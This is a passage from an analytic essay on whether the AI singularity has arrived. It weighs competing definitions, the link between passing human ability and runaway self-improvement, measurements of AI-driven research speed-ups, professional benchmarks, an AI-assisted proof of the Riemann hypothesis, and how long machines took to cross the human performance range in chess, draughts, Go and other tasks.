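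This shows that the word is ambiguous, but not that it's meaningless, since a definition has to be reasonably clear before anyone can find that it isn't met. Marcus can reject a claim without choosing a definition if the claim is false on every one, but he doesn't consider them all. If "singularity" means only that AI is superhuman at many things, as Musk's July post suggests, it has arrived, though that definition is too weak to be of much interest. Riemer and Peter go too far the other way in saying that the term has a precise meaning, taken from Vinge, that requires both superhuman intelligence and self-improvement. Vinge himself wavered over which was essential.

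Some of Marcus's evidence is also weak. He notes that companies have quietly rehired people after claiming that AI let them cut staff. That may mean AI can't do the work, or only that it costs too much. The newspaper report he quotes mentions both costs and limitations.

Loose definitions do make some claims about the singularity impossible to refute. Fortune (2026) contrasts Kurzweil's unmistakable break with Altman's version, in which the change begins while daily life still seems normal. Under Altman's version, each new AI capability could count as a sign that the singularity has arrived, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

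Nick Bostrom has suggested why daily life might seem normal even after we cross a real threshold. In remarks to Business Insider reported in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where people who cross the event horizon can never return but notice no change. He saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement and did not claim that the singularity had already happened. He compared using today's AI, which can't keep learning, to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

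His comparison doesn't support the idea that there is no threshold. An event horizon is an exact boundary, and for a black hole that doesn't rotate, its radius can be calculated from the black hole's mass. Astronauts who knew the mass could work out when they would cross it, even if they felt nothing. Nobody has such a formula for AI. That life still feels normal is not evidence for either side.

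An event horizon matters because nobody who crosses it can come back. The closest equivalent for AI would be the date after which people could no longer stop its development even if they wanted to. That would be a single threshold, and defining it would not require a common scale of intelligence or a choice of tasks. Marcus thinks people could still shut AI down and that greed is the main reason they don't. If he is right, that threshold is still ahead, but competition could make it hard to shut AI down before then.

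## Whether passing human ability must set off an explosion

If passing human ability always set off an intelligence explosion, defining the singularity by either event would give nearly the same date, but if either can happen without the other, the dates could be decades apart. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, experts disagree about how likely AI research is to speed up dramatically as AI does more of it. Some see AI as a mundane extension of the software researchers already use.

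A *general crossover*, in which AI passes professionals at most kinds of work, and an explosion can combine in four ways.

| | Explosion | No explosion |
|---|---|---|
| General crossover | AI takes over AI research, and each version speeds up work on the next | AI does most jobs better than people, but improving it gets harder as fast as research effort grows |
| No general crossover | AI rapidly improves its own design while still trailing people at most work | Progress stalls, or people halt it |

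### Crossover with an explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a version of Good's argument that relies more on the quantity of AI research than on its brilliance. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the amount of cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. This growth has little effect while AI contributes little, but a small contribution could soon become a large one. If AI did 1% as much research as people and its contribution grew 25-fold a year, it would do a quarter as much as people after one year and more than six times as much after two. They conclude that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

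Much of the growth in this argument comes from companies buying chips and training larger models, so the growth could begin without AI improving itself. But the argument requires that research done by AI can truly substitute for human research. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be less explosive in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

AI that passed people at ordinary jobs could also help to cause an explosion by bringing in more revenue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips make AI more capable. AI that could do most paid work would earn far more than AI that could only write software, and so could buy more chips.

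### Crossover without an explosion

Chess engines surpassed human players without a loop of self-improvement, because human programmers kept improving them. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, points out that it improved its play within a fixed learning framework that people had designed. Learning to win at Go didn't make it better at designing such frameworks.

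A general crossover is harder to separate from an explosion, because AI that can do most professional work can presumably do AI research too. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless think Good was wrong to call an explosion certain at that point. They call research *automatable* when AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. If the cost is the same, a company that replaces its researchers with AI gets no more research for its money than before. Any acceleration has to come from later gains in quality or cost, which may shrink as ideas get harder to find.

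A shortage of chips could also stop the loop. In one extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, capability is

C = min(A, T) · T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power available for training. If T stays at 10, better algorithms raise capability until A is also 10 and C is 100. After that, even a brilliant AI researcher can't raise it further without more chips.

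Klainerman, a mathematician, expects something close to this combination. He thinks machines will increasingly outperform people at tasks regarded as measures of intelligence, while people will still make the major improvements in AI that need new ideas. He asks what goal a program could have optimised to discover calculus or the theory of evolution. That is a fair challenge to anyone who expects AI to produce scientific revolutions, but AI may not need a scientific revolution to improve. Redwood Research believes much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that doesn't depend on clever ideas.

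### An explosion before a general crossover

AI can speed up AI research without being good at most jobs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which help to produce everything else. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to enter a self-sustaining acceleration in the near term, probably concentrated in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. A company's AI might then make a string of mathematical discoveries while still being bad at managing hospitals.

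These abilities are already uneven, according to Redwood Research. In early 2026 one of its researchers gave AI agents two very large software projects whose results were easy to check, and the agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work. They could write tests, see what failed and try again, so a bad decision rarely ruined a project. On a difficult AI research task they made about a week's progress at most, because they were poor at finding good ideas and at deciding which to pursue.

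Most AI research resembles that second task more than the software projects. Testing an idea often takes an expensive training run, or good judgement to interpret the result. Redwood Research therefore expects excellence at easily checked software alone to bring a moderate speed-up, after which companies would hit another bottleneck. It also thinks that AI able to do easily checked tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people would accelerate AI research massively, even if it were no better than today's AI at anything else.

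A narrow acceleration might not last. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them, then even making that process free only halves the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of acceleration a *growth spurt*. It ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

On the other hand, a narrow acceleration might spread to other kinds of work. If AI researchers discovered how to make models learn new tasks from a few examples, as people do, AI could quickly catch up in those areas too. The explosion would then come first and cause the general crossover.

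### Neither event

Progress could also stall before either event. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which today's exponential curves turn out to be S-curves, or in which shortages of energy and chips slow AI down. The company considers this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence, since the early part of an S-curve looks exponential.

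People could also stop the process. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Why a large share of the work can bring a small speed-up

In all four combinations, the chance of an explosion depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. That speedup can be surprisingly small even when AI does most of the work. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, and the other 20% takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, with 8 for AI's part and 20 for the rest, so it is about 3.6 times faster overall.

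This is an example of Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − s) + s/k].

| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall, if that part is 10 times faster | Overall, if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

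When AI is extremely fast, most of the speed-up comes from automating the last part of the work. Automating 50% of the work can make the whole process at most 2 times as fast, automating 90% at most 10 times, and automating 99% at most 100 times. A modest speed-up today is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when AI can do nearly everything.

The calculation assumes that people move to whatever work is left. A team might have eight people writing code and two reviewing it. If coding becomes ten times faster but nobody moves to reviewing, the team still approves the same amount of code each week. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a version of this problem at Anthropic, where Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.

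Nor is a speed-up of 3.6 an explosion. If the figure stays at 3.6, progress is faster but doesn't keep accelerating.

### What AI companies have measured

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its work on a six-level scale that Epoch AI devised. The scale runs from no AI involvement to AI working with no human in the loop. At the second-highest level, "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

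Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, meaning it could do large parts of a task under close human direction. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index also measures how much of the work Claude does, not whether it does it better than researchers would. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) draws this distinction in response to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had reported that an unnamed contact at Anthropic expected AI to surpass human researchers within nine months. The contact gave him no evidence for that date.

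Anthropic's estimate of the overall speed-up is much less dramatic than the rise from 1% to 26%. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace.

These figures are compatible. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads goes ten times faster, the 64% on which it collaborates goes one and a half times faster, and the remaining 10% doesn't change. The work as a whole would then go 1.8 times faster. The two speedups are hypothetical, but the example shows that AI can take part in 90% of a company's research without doubling its pace.

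Individual researchers report larger gains. Anthropic staff who used the model Claude Mythos Preview estimated in early 2026 that it made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions this estimate, partly because people use AI for low-value work they would otherwise have skipped, such as making four charts when one would do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also cites METR's finding that people answering such surveys have trouble giving well-calibrated estimates. The same review criticises Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

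OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. A chart from the company's report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows the median OpenAI researcher's spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Researchers presumably find the tools useful if they use them this much, but the spending doesn't show how much faster their research goes.

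METR tried a more direct test using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, though it considers that figure very uncertain. It then gave six AI models the code from an advanced stage of the contest and let each spend up to $10,000. By METR's estimate, people would have gained about 4% for that money. The AI agents made only small contributions, according to The Decoder.

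The agents may have done badly because people had already found the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent with a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low ones. If AI research agents are like this, each new model brings a burst of improvements, which then run out until a later model can find harder ones.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

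People use "recursive self-improvement" so loosely that they can agree on all these measurements and still disagree about whether it has begun. METR (2026) notes that some apply it to any feedback from AI to better AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with full autonomy. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*. It does not have to reach infinity, an outcome Ord considers very unlikely.

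Their test multiplies three quantities.

1. *How much an extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index raises research effort.* This is the quantity they know least about.
2. *How much extra research effort improves algorithms.* Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency.
3. *How much more efficient algorithms raise AI's score.* Past models suggest that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

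If one extra point raises research effort by 15%, efficiency eventually rises by about 15%, which adds another point, and the loop keeps itself going. If the increase is below 15%, each gain is smaller than the last. At 9%, for example, one point leads to about 0.6 of a point, then 0.35, then 0.2, and the whole series adds up to about 2.4 points. In that case, the loop amplifies whatever people add from outside, such as new chips, but can't replace it.

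Cunningham and colleagues base their estimate of 9% per point on the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. Productivity that grows 9% per point quadruples over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would imply growth of only about 4% per point.

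They conclude that the loop was not sustaining itself over this period, but the result is sensitive to how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. They also cite an estimate of tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the formula gives a threshold of about 7% instead of 15%, so 9% would be enough to sustain the loop.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the recent figure would be about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising. Companies have also released stronger models than Claude Opus 4.8, including Claude Fable 5.2, which topped one independent ranking, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The calculation is therefore better evidence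 about 2025 and early 2026 than about the present.

Forecasters also treat automation and acceleration as different questions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of *effective compute* (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI able to build its own successor unaided would exist by the end of 2028. Different people made these forecasts at different times, but one person could hold both views if they expected AI to take over the research without tripling its speed.

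### Results that would decide the question

Passing human ability and runaway self-improvement would prove separable if AI passed people at most work and took over nearly all AI research, yet improved no faster for several years. This test requires governments to let AI do the research, since a legal ban would prevent anyone from seeing what it could have done. The two would also prove separable if AI kept improving faster and faster, with little growth in chips or staff, while employers still needed people for most jobs.

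Passing human ability and runaway self-improvement would look like a single event if the runaway began only when AI could choose research projects and judge the results as well as leading scientists, and if the same judgement made it better than people at most other work. This is plausible, because Redwood Research finds that poor judgement holds AI back in many fields. But it also finds that good judgement in one field doesn't currently carry over well to others. If that continues, AI could learn to run a laboratory long before it could run a school.

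A sudden jump in AI's abilities wouldn't by itself show that a self-improvement loop had caused it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* attributes much of the jump that came with Claude Mythos Preview to larger or better pretraining. If Anthropic simply used more computing power, progress should slow again once its spending returns to the earlier trend.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looks at several signs, including benchmark results, AI companies' revenue and the price of computing power. He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress greatly. Rising compute prices would fit both a loop in which algorithms improve faster than factories can supply chips and an ordinary increase in customers.

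An experiment inside an AI company would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, with equal staff and chips, and compare their progress over several months. If a model one point better on Epoch's index produced much more than 15% extra progress, the self-improvement loop would probably be strong enough to sustain itself. Redwood Research thinks that reliable measurements are difficult but feasible, and would change minds on both sides. One of its researchers would expect powerful AI much sooner if the gains proved larger than he believes, and guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect it later if the gains proved smaller.

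## Which humans, which tasks and at what cost

The randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues want would compare one AI model with another. Comparing a model with people takes more decisions, because anyone who claims that AI has passed human ability has to choose a human standard, a set of tasks, a success rate and a price. Until they have fixed all four, they can't date the crossover, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

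### A test built from professional work

OpenAI introduced a test called GDPval in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations in which people mainly work with information, including law, financial analysis and mechanical engineering, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task calls for a finished product, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and a typical one takes an experienced person about seven hours.

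An expert compares an AI's work with that of another professional in the same occupation, without knowing which is which, and says which is better or that they are equally good. The main score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

A score of 50% on this measure is slightly below parity with professionals, though people often treat it as parity, because ties count in the AI's favour. If graders prefer the AI's work in 40% of comparisons, the professional's in 50% and neither in the other 10%, the AI scores 50% even though it loses more often than it wins. Two equally good workers with that many ties would each score 55%. A score of 50% also doesn't mean that AI can do half of the work, since it can lose a comparison with a usable brief or win one because the professional had a bad day.

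Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6% when the test launched. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which it called its first model to perform at or above human expert level. It reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April. By this test, AI passed professionals in late 2025. OpenAI designed the test and reported the winning scores, which is a reason for caution, although a rival's model led the first results.

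### Which humans

GDPval compares the AI with one experienced professional at a time, and a stricter standard would push back the date at which AI counts as having caught up. Suppose an AI's work is as good as professionals' work on average and varies in quality in the same way. It would beat any one of them half the time. If it had to beat the best of five professionals' attempts, it would win only one time in six, because each of the six attempts is equally likely to be the best. Against the best of twenty, it would win less than 5% of the time. A company with one lawyer and a firm with twenty could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same AI had caught up.

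A team sets an even higher standard if its members can divide the work and catch each other's mistakes. A professional who uses AI also sets a higher standard, which rises whenever the AI improves. The AI passes this standard only when the professional no longer adds anything, which is close to what Cotra calls supremacy.

The average person is a much easier standard for most office work. Few non-lawyers could draft a usable legal brief, so AI presumably passed the average adult at that task well before it passed lawyers. But this standard doesn't always give an early date, because on some tasks ordinary people did far better than the best AI systems until very recently.

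### Which tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test gives players a series of small video games without instructions, and they have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People could solve all of the games. The best leading model scored 0.5%, in the same month that OpenAI reported 83% on GDPval. The choice of test therefore determined whether AI appeared to be well past the human standard or to have barely begun to approach it.

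The gap closed within six months. When the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which gives every company's model the same conditions. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as a game goes on.

The foundation rightly uses the 62.7% figure for comparison with other models, since the software would otherwise confuse the comparison. The higher figure seems more relevant to whether machines have passed people, because customers buy a model together with the software around it, and nobody would test people's ability after taking away their notebooks. This holds only if the software is of general use, since a program written for these particular games would contain some of its programmers' understanding of them.

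Even 62.7% may be closer to the human level than it looks. Under the launch rules, the score for a level was the number of moves a good first-time human player needed divided by the number the AI needed, with the result squared. An AI that solved every level but took 26% more moves than that player would score about 63%. The score therefore depends on the AI's efficiency relative to a human as well as on which levels it solves, but a reader who sees only the percentage might take it for the share of games solved.

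The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, is more like GDPval. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, video and product design. Half took the freelancers more than about 11 hours. Evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first results, in October 2025, the best AI agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Only a month earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 had come close to parity on GDPval.

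That figure describes the systems of autumn 2025, and companies have since released several generations of stronger ones. The contrast with GDPval is still informative because the two tests date from almost the same time. Both use paid work and human professionals, but a GDPval task is self-contained and has clear instructions. A freelance project often involves many files, specialised software and hours of checking how the result looks or sounds, and one serious flaw can make the whole project unacceptable.

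This bears on Epoch AI's objection that models reached parity on GDPval but the economy changed little. GDPval may leave out much of what makes people worth employing, such as finding out what a client really wants, or employers may be slow to adopt AI that could already do the work. Freelance projects help distinguish these explanations, because a client who hires a new person for each job has no staff to dismiss and little to reorganise. If AI could have done such projects in autumn 2025, clients could have switched within weeks. The 2.5% result suggests that slow adoption was not the main obstacle then, at least for this kind of work.

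AI did match professionals at the tasks in GDPval. Epoch's objection shows only that this was not enough for a singularity defined by growth.

### How often the machine has to succeed

METR's time horizon makes the third choice explicit. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. It then fits a curve to the results, because AI tends to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The curve has the form

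P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the AI's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, and later revised the estimate slightly. The first figures put b at about 0.58. With that value, the formula gives task lengths for higher success rates.

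| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |

The last two rows extend the curve too far for their exact values to be trusted, but the direction is clear. An AI that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person half a day may be reliable only on tasks that take a person minutes. The gap also affects forecasts that extrapolate time horizons to a date, since the 80% line reaches any given task length later than the 50% line.

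The appropriate success rate depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily people notice it. A programmer who can test each attempt in seconds can tolerate half of them failing. A hospital that discovers a wrong dose only when the patient gets worse would want a rate far above 80%. People also fail at some of METR's tasks, so requiring 100% would be stricter than the human standard. METR's task times come from people's successful attempts.

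METR estimated that the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is "at least 16 hours" and considers readings above that length unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, and it has few very long ones. If only six tasks were longer than 16 hours and an AI had an even chance at each, it would solve exactly three only 31% of the time. It would solve two or fewer 34% of the time and four or more another 34%, and each result would lead to a different horizon estimate. Adding longer tasks would fix this, but paying skilled people to spend weeks on each one is expensive.

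### At what price

OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 completed GDPval tasks more than 11 times as fast as professionals and at less than 1% of the cost. That comparison excludes the time and cost of having people check the results.

Suppose a professional who earns $60 an hour takes seven hours to do a task, at a cost of $420, and an AI does it for $4. If a professional then spends an hour and a half checking the AI's work, at $90, and has to redo 30% of tasks from scratch, at an average of $126 per task, the total is $220. The AI's work is 99% cheaper than the professional's, but the total cost falls by only about half. If checking takes four hours and half of the tasks need redoing, the total is $454, which is more than the task would cost without the AI. The two cases differ only in how often the AI's work is good enough and how hard that is to judge.

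At the other extreme, companies can pay for results that no ordinary customer would buy. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe the flow of fluids. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that OpenAI spent $15 million and ran 10,000 AI systems in parallel. That money would pay a mathematician $150,000 a year for a hundred years. It looks expensive next to the $1 million prize for the problem, but cheap if another hundred years of human work would not have solved it. Applying a definition that requires AI to be both better and cheaper than people therefore requires an estimate of what people would have achieved with the same money, and nobody has a good estimate for unsolved problems.

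### Whether the Riemann hypothesis is proved

The hardest human standard to surpass is everything people have ever achieved. Levent Alpöge's announcement on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis is the best test of it so far. The hypothesis is that, for a certain function, the zeros that matter for the distribution of primes all lie on a single line. Mathematicians had already shown that at least 41.6% of them do, as Anthropic explained in an August post about its own work on the function. The company did not then expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

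Reports differ about whether the proof is established. Within a day or so of the announcement, ETV Bharat called the claim unverified, as did Bloomberg's reporters Eisenstadt and Metz in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. That was a sensible starting point, since people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. But even in December, The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still treated the proof as unverified.

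Much of the disagreement is about what verification means. Alpöge released his proof not as an ordinary paper but as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

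The checkers had to rule out several ways a computer could accept a bad proof. One was that the code might prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, raised this general worry in a news report that appears in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, though he was already 98% or 99% certain the proof was right. The checkers therefore took the statement of the hypothesis from the library, where experts had vetted it earlier, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

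The code might also rely on a hidden assumption. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keeps a public log of the checks. ENTER.CO reports that by 22 November the log showed that the five central theorems depended only on three standard axioms.

The checking software could also have had a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's core in different languages, and that the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Several of these programs accepted the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, two of the checkers have a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

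The theorem is therefore about as certain as computer checking can make it, but it still lacks human understanding and official recognition. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thinks the proof is extremely likely to be correct but says that no human understands it yet. Techno-Science reports that Alpöge himself does not yet follow every argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute had not decided what to do about the prize, whose rules predate modern AI.

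### Who beat whom

Even a correct proof doesn't settle which machine beat which humans. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". As an example, he says Claude suggested a value for a quantity on which part of the argument depends, and Alpöge expected that value to astonish other mathematicians.

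Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, which suggests that they succeeded as a team. Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere* reports that it was unclear how much each of them had contributed and how much computing power they had used. But Alpöge has had difficulty following the whole proof, and he can't have supplied the arguments that he doesn't yet understand. It seems that Claude did mathematics beyond what Alpöge could do, and that an expert's direction was still useful and perhaps essential.

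Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of more than 900 pages on the same day, after almost 12 years of work without AI. Brian Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, while Masullo says it is not ready to submit. If the proof holds up, the hypothesis was within reach of the best humans, and the machine's advantage was speed. Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks, roughly a hundredth of the time.

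### What one feat can prove

One success shows that an AI can do a task, but not how reliably. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of proving a certain theorem each time it tries. After 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one proof is 95%. In mathematics this is almost as good as being right every time, because a program such as Lean can check each attempt and discard the failures. A manager given 300 plans for reorganising a company has no such program to find the one excellent plan. A very low success rate can therefore be enough for superhuman results when answers are easy to check, but useless when they are not.

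A company can also attempt many famous problems and announce only those its AI solves. This objection is weaker than usual for the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky argues that earlier successes might have come from problems that happened to suit AI, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI.

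His argument is strongest for fields that resemble mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that such intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. The proof doesn't settle which view is right, because Claude had a formal goal and a perfect way to check its work, and most tasks have neither.

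The proof is better evidence against confident claims about what AI can't do. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems would be solved by the end of the year. These forecasters knew about the earlier AI results and still expected the best humans to stay ahead for longer. People who are equally sure that machines are decades behind in some other field should probably be less sure now.

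Some mathematicians have already declared a crossover. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental endeavour. Bridson made a broader claim, telling the BBC that people should no longer underestimate AI's raw intellectual ability compared with their own, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

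*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) discusses a remark by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison also fits the Riemann proof, perhaps in a way he did not intend. Deep Blue beat Kasparov years before computers routinely beat grandmasters, and a machine could similarly produce one proof while usually failing at problems of this difficulty. The 706 results that OpenAI released together in October make it less likely that the machine usually fails at ordinary research problems.

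Even within mathematics, whether AI has passed human ability depends on the task. If the task is to prove theorems, Claude and one expert have done what generations of mathematicians could not. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week, doubts that this is mathematics at all, and compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. Anyone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true will not care how Claude proved it. But mathematicians also expected a solution to teach them something, and by that standard the work is unfinished until somebody, possibly Claude, can explain why the proof works.

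## How long machines take to pass from weak to strong human performance

The *human range* is the span of performance on a task from a weak or novice human to the best human. The longer machines take to cross it, the more the choice of human standard matters. If they take decades, there is a long period in which they beat some people and lose to others, whereas if they take months, they pass weak and strong humans at nearly the same time.

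### Five crossings

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, has estimated how long machines took to pass from weak to strong human performance at several tasks.

| Task | Weak human level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 |
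| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Estimates depend on how researchers define the start and end points. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, from a beginner's 800 to the human record of 2882. The start date comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who seems to have given no source for it. The end date is better supported, since the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list in 2006. Using Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov as the end point would give 40 years, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall.

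*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) counts from 1956, when Arthur Samuel showed a program on television that could easily beat novices. It counts to the match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook took the title without winning a game, so machines may have passed the best human a little later.

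*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives only informed guesses for when programs entered the human range, because early Go programs didn't play in human tournaments and so had no ratings. It dates the end of the crossing to 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. A version from later that year won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him. The later version would therefore have been the favourite against Ke Jie even if the earlier one's true chance of beating him in each game had been only a little over 11%.

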